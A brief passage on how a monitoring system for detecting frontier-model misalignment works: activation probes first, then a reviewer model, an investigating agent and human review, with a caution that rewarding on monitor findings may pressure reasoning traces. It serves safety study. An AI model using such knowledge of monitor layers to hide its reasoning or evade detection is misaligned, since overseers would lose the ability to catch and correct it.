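OpenAI already uses some evidence that doesn't depend on reasoning traces. The first layer of the monitoring system in OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) uses probes that read the model's activations. Later layers use a reviewer model, an investigating agent and further automated investigation before people respond. If developers then use the monitors' findings to decide what to reward, some pressure on the traces could return even though no grader reads them.
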